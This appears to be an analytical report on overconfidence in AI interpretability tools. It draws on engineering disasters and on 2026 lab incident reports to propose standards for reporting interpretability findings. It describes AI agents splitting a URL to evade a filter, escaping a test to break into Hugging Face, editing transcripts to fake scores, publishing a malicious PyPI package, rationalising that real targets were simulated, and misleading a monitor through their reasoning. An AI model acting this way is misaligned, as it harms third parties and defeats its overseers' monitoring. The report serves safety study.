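In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives the formula in its 2003 report:

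p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_P^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is the speed at which it hits the tile head-on. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had tested the formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. They estimated the piece that hit Columbia at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest piece tested. The formula was valid for diameters of up to 2 inches, but they entered 6 inches. Tripling the diameter triples the predicted depth if the shape and everything else stay the same, but nobody had tested whether that held for such large pieces.

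Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have let hot gas burn through the wing during reentry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces of debris and didn't account for the stronger lower layer of each tile. Both reasons made sense for small pieces, but a program that overestimates damage from small pieces might underestimate it from large ones.

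The engineers used a similar formula for the panels on the front edge of the wing, which earlier engineers had calibrated with pieces of ice. The formula predicted that debris hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. In one scenario they considered, the foam hit at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports that the foam punched a hole in the wing and that investigators also produced a hole in an impact test.

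The engineers knew their analysis was uncertain and wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit. Their co-leader, Rodney Rocha, wrote on 21 January that without better images, the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". NASA had made a preliminary request for such images by the next morning, but cancelled it within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, had asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for images. The managers said they didn't. When the engineers heard there would be no images, they concluded that they couldn't show a "mandatory" need for them, since they would have needed the images to show how serious the damage was.

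On 24 January the engineers presented their results and stressed the uncertainties. They had found no threat to the flight in the cases they had finished, but one case was still open. An hour later, another manager summarised the work for Ham's team without showing the engineers' slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham restated the conclusion as no risk to the flight, with perhaps some tiles to replace afterwards. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes contained nothing about the foam. The engineers' qualifications were dropped before the decision was made, as in the earlier example of the search for a deception circuit.

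Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Images of the wing would have saved them only if NASA could then have repaired it or rescued the crew. But managers gave up their best chance of finding out that the analysis was wrong when they decided not to take images.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

Banks often limit their traders' risk with a measure called value at risk, which estimates how large a loss would be on a bad day, such as one expected only once in 20 trading days. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase changed the model it used to calculate value at risk for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The new model showed much less risk than the old one. The portfolio went on to lose the bank at least $6.2 billion.

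The main investigation of the loss is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to Mother Jones' account of the findings, *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013), the bank got around its risk rules by changing how it measured risk, and approval for the changes went up to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

A new model can weaken a limit that stays the same on paper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model puts the value at risk at $120 million, so the traders have to reduce their positions. If a new model halves the estimate to $60 million, they are within the limit and can add two thirds more risk. If the old model was right, the value at risk would then be $200 million, twice the limit, even though nobody decided to raise the limit.

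According to the advocacy group Demos, the traders added more risk to try to recover their losses. Demos also criticises the bank for introducing the new model in a hurry. Banks usually run a new model alongside the old one for several months so that they can investigate any differences before relying on it.

A lower risk estimate isn't necessarily worse, since a new model can correct a mistake in the old one. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) argues that JPMorgan knew its new model would let traders take much bigger risks, and rejects the impression the bank gave that the model simply contained a serious error. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the bank withdrew the model in May 2012, but four months later made another model change, which reduced its overall value at risk by 20 per cent.

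These accounts are hostile, and none proves what the people who approved the model believed. But the Senate investigators also found that managers had pressured traders to understate losses by about $660 million, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. The bank's regulator had received reports that the bank had breached its risk limits hundreds of times. At the Senate hearing, one of the regulator's officials agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a warning sign.

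### How closely the cases match the worry

Risk compensation starts with people feeling better protected. If they had already decided to relax a precaution, the tool may only have given them a justification. The order of events can therefore help to separate the two:

| Case | When people gave up the safeguard | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 design | Before the 1983 safety analysis | Probably risk compensation, but saving money may also explain it |
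| Yakima hospital | After AECL claimed a huge improvement | Risk compensation |
| Challenger | After earlier flights survived erosion | Misreading of a safety margin |
| Columbia | Before the engineers presented their results | Schedule pressure and prior belief, with the analysis as support |
| JPMorgan | When the new model lowered measured risk | Disputed, but probably a way around a limit |

AECL was already offering the complete Therac-25 in late 1982, so the 1983 analysis can't have persuaded it to leave out the interlocks. If the company was overconfident, its confidence must have come from something else, such as its experience with earlier software. Leveson and Turner note that companies also drop hardware backups because they don't think these are worth the expense. Leveson and Turner couldn't get detailed information about how AECL managed its software, so they can't settle whether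 overconfidence or expense mattered more.

The Yakima case is a closer parallel to overconfidence in interpretability tools because the staff had a reason to suspect the machine and set that reason aside after hearing that the machine was much safer. The safeguard they gave up was further investigation of an injury, rather than a physical device. A lab would do something similar if its testers noticed odd behaviour in a model but stopped investigating because an interpretability tool had found nothing.

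NASA officials treated evidence that Challenger's O-rings were failing as a measure of how much strength they had left. They weren't compensating for a new protection, because nobody had added one. An interpretability team could make a similar mistake if a tool detected signs of deception well below the level at which the model had misbehaved in tests. The team might call the difference a safety margin, even though it had expected no such signs and didn't know what had produced them.

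On 17 January, before the engineers had started their analysis, Columbia's managers agreed that the foam posed no safety problem. They were under pressure to complete a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and a serious foam problem could have delayed the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers were mostly worried about the schedule. Crater still played a part, since one manager wanted to wait for the analysis before asking for images. But Crater's prediction was alarming, so people were overconfident in their reasons for disregarding it, not in the tool itself.

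The engineers had told managers about the uncertainties, so better reporting alone might not have changed the decision. If JPMorgan chose its model because of the result it gave, a more accurate description of the model wouldn't have helped either. Both cases might have needed someone outside the project with the power to insist on the images or the old risk limit.

### Hindsight and missing successes

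Accident reports can't show how often replacing a safeguard with a tool leads to an accident. Suppose 200 organisations did this and four had accidents. Investigators would write four reports, each describing a lost safeguard. They could write the same four reports if only eight organisations had done it and four had accidents, but the risk would then be 50 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

Replacing hardware protections with software is common. In 1993 Leveson and Turner wrote that it was happening in aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapon systems. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson added in a follow-up article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups companies still use. Many of these systems may be as safe as the ones they replaced, or safer, but accident investigations cover only the ones that fail.

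Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Columbia board lists eight missed opportunities to learn about the damage, including a failure to ask an astronaut for more video of the fuel tank. If Columbia had landed safely, hardly anyone would have called that a mistake. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and each time the people who expected a safe landing had been right.

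Records from before the accident help correct for this. Rocha asked for images while the shuttle was still in orbit. Ham wrote at the time that NASA's reason for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam "was lousy then and still is". These messages show that people recognised the problem without knowing how the flight would end. There is less evidence of this kind about the Therac-25. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated those accidents, so she and Turner had to work from lawsuits, letters and government documents.

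Even a complete record can't isolate the effect of overconfidence. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. AECL also lacked a system for following up reports of injuries, and NASA had schedule problems unrelated to Crater.

Feynman partly dealt with the selection problem by examining parts that hadn't failed. Challenger's three main engines all worked properly on its last flight, but he checked whether NASA had treated their faults the same way as those in the boosters, and found that it had loosened its standards for the engines too.

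NASA originally required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the running time it was approving. It later applied this rule to individual parts. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades. NASA argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights and replace the blades in time.

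Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. So a weaker rule backed by inspections may have been safe enough, and it didn't cause an accident on that flight. The same habit of loosening standards can evidently go on for some time without doing harm, which makes it harder for an organisation to notice.

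His account also describes when giving up such a margin might be reasonable. The US aviation regulator was considering whether to give engine makers credit for the time a crack takes to grow, but only if they analysed it carefully with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. None of these conditions held for the shuttle's engines. Crater was used outside its known range by a factor of 400 in volume. An interpretability tool tested only on planted flaws would probably also be outside its known range if a lab used it to rule out flaws that had arisen on their own.

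## How AI labs have used interpretability evidence so far

AI labs publish two kinds of document that show how much weight they give their interpretability tools. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the lab tested it. In a risk report, a lab argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, including unreleased ones. Anthropic writes at length about its use of these tools, so most of what outsiders can check concerns Claude.

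### What the system cards report

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed some of the model's internal representations of a scenario being fake. Claude then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising that they were tests. Suppressing a representation can also disturb a model in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

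This case is the reverse of the worry about overconfidence. An interpretability tool gave people a reason to put less trust in behavioural tests that had made the model look safe, though Anthropic still released the model.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 produced similar evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to find cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and checked these cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The auditors used the NLA readings mainly as leads, as they did with Claude's Russian answers.

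Later system cards add evidence that a model's chain of thought leaves things out. Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, citing tests in the card for Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, reports a further change. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities.

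The findings about unspoken thoughts led Anthropic to discount some behavioural results, look into its training data and put more effort into monitoring activations, all of which make a lab more careful.

### The argument in the August 2026 risk report

A risk report has to combine evidence like this into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly assesses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its first part covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. For example, a model that helps with safety research might alter the results.

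*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of this part, explains that Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. They include doing safety research badly on purpose, planting weaknesses in code for a later model to use, and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic then divides misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, into three kinds. For each kind it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to get past the company's safeguards. Its conclusions are roughly these:

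| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of the argument depends on a further claim, that Claude is unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee it. The fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment in Claude is good evidence that there isn't any if Claude couldn't hide it, but much weaker evidence if it could.

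*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes this as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That reasoning is valid, because a clean reading is also evidence, but its strength depends on the miss rate. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's checks miss 10 per cent of severe misalignment in models that can't hide it and 95 per cent in models that can. As in the earlier calculations, assume a 5 per cent prior chance of severe misalignment and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Finding nothing then lowers the risk to about 0.8 per cent if there is a 5 per cent chance that the model can hide misalignment, but only to about 1.9 per cent if that chance is 30 per cent.

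Besides having seen no severe misalignment in these two models, Anthropic argues that earlier Claude models had similar training and showed none either, and that models its researchers had deliberately made misaligned were easy to notice. It became less confident in the second argument after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic also says it has tested whether its alignment assessment still works on a model that recognises when it is being tested.

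The claim about safeguards itself depends on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make more than one harmful attempt, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors them, its monitors would detect at least one, and its staff would then prevent the catastrophe. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time.

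None of the report's eight main claims is about interpretability as such. Interpretability tools would be most useful in supporting the claims about covert capabilities and the alignment assessment, since both depend on whether Claude has intentions that it doesn't write down. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic modestly described its interpretability investigations as "exploratory" and covered them briefly, alongside tests of sabotage skills and exercises with model organisms.

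In one case in the August report, an NLA reading counted against the model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a web page but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into pieces to get past it. In its chain of thought, the agent described this as a harmless connection test, but Anthropic said the NLA text confirmed that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. The agent's actions already suggested this, so people could have reached the same conclusion without the NLA reading.

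Anthropic also raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and 凤凰网 adds that the company said its overall uncertainty had increased. Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low". In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. It also admitted to errors it considered tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

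The rating therefore rose because of models' behavior. Nothing in this history suggests that interpretability results showing no problems had kept it lower before then.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The clearest example of an interpretability tool in daily use is Google's set of probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. A company with such probes could be tempted to run its slower, more expensive monitors on less traffic. But tests by Kramár and colleagues suggest that this needn't raise risk if the expensive monitors are used only when the probe's result is uncertain.

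In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to investigate why training a model on bad answers in one narrow subject could make it misbehave in many others. They found a "toxic persona" feature that helped explain the change and could serve as a warning sign. Because this was research into a cause, it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI would give such a feature when deciding whether to release a model.

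OpenAI had a more urgent reason to examine a model's internals after its agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used.

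Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also looked into ways of faking or deleting the transcripts because they thought someone would use them for scoring, and METR found successful small-scale edits in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

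The reports mention no interpretability readings, so nobody in this case relied too much on one. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry supports that kind of monitoring but argues that it can't replace reading what a model computes.

### Anthropic's first account of its own incidents

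After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. All three happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up target and find hidden information.

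The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review.

The incident that later worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. The model found a document telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find money for a phone number before discovering a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

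Early on, Claude wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this was the real internet, and that such an attack would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

In July Anthropic accepted much of this account. It wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it said Mythos 5 had gone too far regardless of what it believed. It also noted that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on, while an internal research model had stopped its attack after realising the same.

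If Claude had only made a reasonable mistake about where it was, better test environments would mostly solve the problem. This assurance came from what the models had written, and no interpretability tool had contributed to it.

### How Anthropic withdrew the assurance

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) took back part of the first account. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. By then it had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

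Anthropic now blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which it kept trying to complete its task even when this could do harm.

The clearest evidence of bias in Mythos 5 came from comparing its judgments during the incident with those of new copies of the same model. Researchers showed the copies each tool result Claude had received, one at a time, and asked whether it looked like the output of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In the original run, Claude had clearly called new evidence a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions.

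The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the researchers asked the new copies directly but didn't instruct the original model to comment. The original didn't address the question in 27 per cent of its actions. But in 72 per cent, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, so silence doesn't fully explain the gap. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs when it saw them without the history of the attack.

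The internal research model showed a smaller gap than Mythos 5. Copies of it judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be real, against 31 per cent in its original reasoning. These figures cover only the period when the model was working out whether the internet was real, so the two models' gaps aren't directly comparable.

Researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, then reran the model from that point. They added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted against targets outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, much the same as before. When they added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route,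 though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

If the mistaken belief had been the main cause of Claude's behaviour, weakening it should have changed that behaviour. Claude didn't change course until the evidence against the belief was unmistakable. This test is stronger than reading the chain of thought because it checks whether the stated reason made a difference. The edited runs were still imperfect copies of the original, since the added signs and simulated responses couldn't exactly reproduce the real environment.

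Other results suggest that Claude's tendency to continue what it was already doing mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Claude 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing Claude had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when Claude had taken three more turns.

Claude's answers also varied with their apparent audience. Normally, 13 per cent of them acknowledged possible harm, but this rose to 27 per cent when researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

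### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic also compared what Claude wrote with its activations, using NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens averages the activations that come before a given word in a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. If an activation looks like those that usually precede "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt even if it doesn't write the word.

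When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens showed raised scores for words expressing uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of text positions, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable sentences. The difference is small, and most of the signal also appeared in the comparison sentences.

The NLA output was similarly suggestive. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Claude referred to a simulation (19 per cent), the NLA text indicated that something was real. In one example, Claude wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA text described a real one.

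Anthropic gives a comparison rate for the T-lens but not for the NLAs' 19 per cent, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLA output would describe something as real in an ordinary simulation. Anthropic did exclude passages where Claude's own words nearby mentioned the possibility that the environment was real. But the NLA output could still have reflected the realistic web pages and addresses Claude had just seen, even if Claude didn't believe they were real.

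The researchers then applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. In 103 of these, about 4 per cent, they repeatedly found descriptions of Claude rationalising, such as building a justification for continuing. They noted that this could be innocent, because Claude was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and the NLA may simply have described that text.

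The researchers ran something closer to a null test on the internal research model. In 225 answers, the model had said that it wouldn't proceed against real targets, but it carried on with its task in 210 of them. NLAs gave a consistent sign of rationalising in 10 of those 210. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If they had only the remaining 15 answers to compare, they would expect less than one case at the same rate, so finding none would be unsurprising.

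Anthropic's conclusions from its Mythos 5 results fit the evidence. It calls the results inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly suggested" that Claude's statements might sometimes have been inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. It also says it found no evidence that Claude was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Anthropic's researchers said they take results from NLAs and the T-lens more seriously when both point to the same concept, because NLAs can invent things and the T-lens gives only scores for single words. They still trust the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the investigation began because people had trusted the chain of thought too much, but it also shows that Anthropic didn't respond by trusting activations too much instead.

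The original error therefore came from reading text, and interpretability helped to correct it. Its help was limited, because the comparison of 79 with 1 per cent and the edited transcripts would have cast serious doubt on the first account even without activation readings. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic based its conclusions on the transcript, follow-up questions and edited runs, which showed that the model identified its target as real but rarely addressed whether it had permission to attack it.

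### A monitor that believed the model

The same written reasoning also misled an automated safeguard. The August risk report describes a monitor in which Claude Opus 4.8 checks transcripts for sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. When Anthropic later ran it on the incidents, it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was happening in a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, instructions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

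This weakens the risk report's argument that Anthropic would probably detect a harmful attempt. Two safeguards also failed together, because the monitor and the people who wrote the July account both relied on Claude's explanation.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript wouldn't solve the problem, because a lab that did so might catch the first attack but miss the one by the internal research model. The monitor would have flagged that attack, but probably only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm it was doing.

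Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have done better, stopping all three of the original incidents. Each version, judging by actions alone, flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in every transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic had deliberately switched them off to measure what the models could do, because the classifiers block so much that the exercises would have been impossible. This would have been safe if the exercises had really been cut off from the internet.

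Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audit hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe, although it had described milder examples of the same tendencies in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details.

### Goals for interpretability and changes of strategy

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tools he hoped for to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of faults, and worried that AI was advancing too quickly for the tools to be ready in time.

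The goal is demanding, but meeting it would still leave a lot of risk. A tool that detected 51 per cent of problems would detect most of them, yet on the earlier assumptions, a clean reading from it would lower a 5 per cent risk only to about 2.6 per cent. Amodei presumably hoped for a much better tool. But someone who heard that a model had passed a test that reliably detects most problems could easily conclude that the model was safe.

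The field's aims have since become more practical. In December 2025, after disappointing results with SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in Smith, Nanda and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. It would instead choose safety problems it was well placed to solve and judge its progress by empirical results. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments. The incidents of 2026 were behaviours of this kind.

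Anthropic's team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

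One reason is that a model's text may be becoming less informative. Besides the finding about Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that recent incidents have created a need for investigators who can work out what a model was thinking when it acted.

These changes could reduce or increase overconfidence. A team that no longer promises complete understanding gives managers less reason to expect it, and practical tasks make it easier to measure how often a tool fails. But if the chain of thought becomes less useful, labs will have to rely more on activations, even if the tools for reading them are still unreliable.

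### Whether any lab has loosened a safeguard

None of these documents shows a lab loosening a safeguard because of an interpretability result. Some of the results they describe gave reason for more caution, such as the audit that made Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour look less reassuring. Anthropic tightened its precautions after the incidents, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its better containment and monitoring and its new practices for outside evaluators. The company now has monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment.

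There is one clear case of Anthropic dropping a precaution and regretting it. While training Mythos 5, it used a few exercises to teach the model to respect limits. In one kind, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get round the obstacle. Researchers weren't sure the exercises helped, and weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy.

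Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but Anthropic judged the difference to be within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Researchers later trained a version with a wider set of exercises and scored its biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

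This resembles the third step of the worry in some respects, since the lab had a commercial motive, the measured loss looked small, and the lab dropped a precaution. But the reassurance came from behavioural tests, and the main motive was usability. The case shows that a lab can give up a precaution based on an uncertain measurement, which makes the worry about interpretability more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

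Outsiders would probably miss some cases in which an interpretability result led a lab to reduce its safety checks. A lab might shorten testing by a week, have people read fewer transcripts, or let a manager approve a release after reading a brief summary, and its system card might not mention any of this. Outsiders would need internal messages and drafts to connect such a change to an interpretability result. Investigators of the Columbia accident had emails and minutes from before the shuttle broke up, but the public has no comparable record of an AI release.

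Even outside reviewers have had restricted access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore judge Anthropic's written argument, but could not check it against the company's transcripts or ask staff how they had used the evidence. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

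In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, was moderately reassured by how many embarrassing details Anthropic had disclosed, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Frequent disclosure makes it more likely that Anthropic would report loosening a safeguard. But the company can only disclose what it has noticed, and people who trust a tool too much may not recognise a shorter test as a lost precaution.

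METR's investigation of the four incidents could reveal how Anthropic came to its first, overconfident account. Under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, Anthropic is giving METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information. A lab's decisions to release its models would need a separate, similar inquiry, because this one is about the incidents.

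## How labs should state their confidence in interpretability findings

If labs reported interpretability results in a standard format, outsiders could more easily tell whether a lab had relied too heavily on a result. A standard format would also help the lab's own managers, who may see only a one-line summary.

Most of what such a standard needs already exists. Interpretability researchers have proposed rules for reporting their findings, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have worked out ways to express uncertainty, and outside reviewers have told Anthropic what its risk reports lack. The combination below is new and untried, as are the proposals to file readings before release, to grade confidence by how a lab tested its tool, and to follow two rules when making decisions.

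### Saying how much the analysis covered

Barez and colleagues want every report to state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the analysts examined, which tools they used and what those tools can't do. If the analysts looked only at the tenth of a model's components that a method rated most important, they should write that they found no deception circuit within that tenth, never that none exists.

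A lab that reports what fraction of a model's activity it examined needs to say whether it is counting sessions, activations or layers. Suppose a lab uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA) at one layer of its model. It picks 4,000 coding sessions at random from 200,000 and reads 50 activations in each. If each session has 10,000 activations at that layer, the lab has read 0.5 per cent of them in 2 per cent of the sessions, or one activation in 10,000 at that layer. Reporting only that it "examined 4,000 sessions" would make the coverage sound much greater.

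A lab can also misjudge the full set of data it needs to check. Anthropic missed the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents at first because it scanned only the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incident was in another set of transcripts, in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A good coverage statement would give both numbers, because Claude reviewed only about 2 per cent of the transcripts and never saw anything the first stage missed.

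### Five ways to test an explanation

Coverage describes how much the analysts looked at, but not whether their explanation of it is right. Barez and colleagues propose testing explanations on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers change those parts of the model? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
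| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of test inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starting values |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | How much of the behaviour disappears without them |
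| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

Causal validity has three scores of its own:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the parts switched off / normal behaviour)

sufficiency = behaviour with everything else switched off / normal behaviour

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and the control behaviours

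Suppose a model falsely reports 40 per cent of its failed software tests as passed, and researchers think they have found the circuit responsible. Switching off the circuit cuts the rate to 10 per cent, so necessity is 75 per cent. Switching off everything else instead gives a rate of 20 per cent, so sufficiency is 50 per cent and the circuit can't be the whole explanation. If switching off the circuit also changes two unrelated behaviours by 5 percentage points each, the drop in false reports makes up 30 of the 40 points of total change, so specificity is 75 per cent.

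These scores mean little without a comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend also switching off random components of the same total size as the circuit. If that lowered false reports to 36 per cent, the random components would have a necessity of 10 per cent, and the circuit's 75 per cent would be impressive. If it lowered them to 12 per cent, the random components would have a necessity of 70 per cent, and the circuit's score would be barely better than chance damage.

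They ask researchers to publish results on all five dimensions, including the unfavourable ones, along with failures and behaviours the method couldn't explain. They admit that testing everything is expensive, that studies with people are slow, and that there is no theory for deciding what score is good enough.

For safety decisions, these tests leave a further gap because they all start from a behaviour that researchers can already produce with a set of prompts. When a tool finds no problem, that result concerns behaviour nobody has seen, so the tool could score well on every dimension and still miss most hidden flaws. Labs therefore have to measure the miss rate separately. Barez and colleagues' own advice on auditing supports this, since it prioritises recall (the share of problems a method finds) and real cases.

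### Null tests, simpler methods and the miss rate

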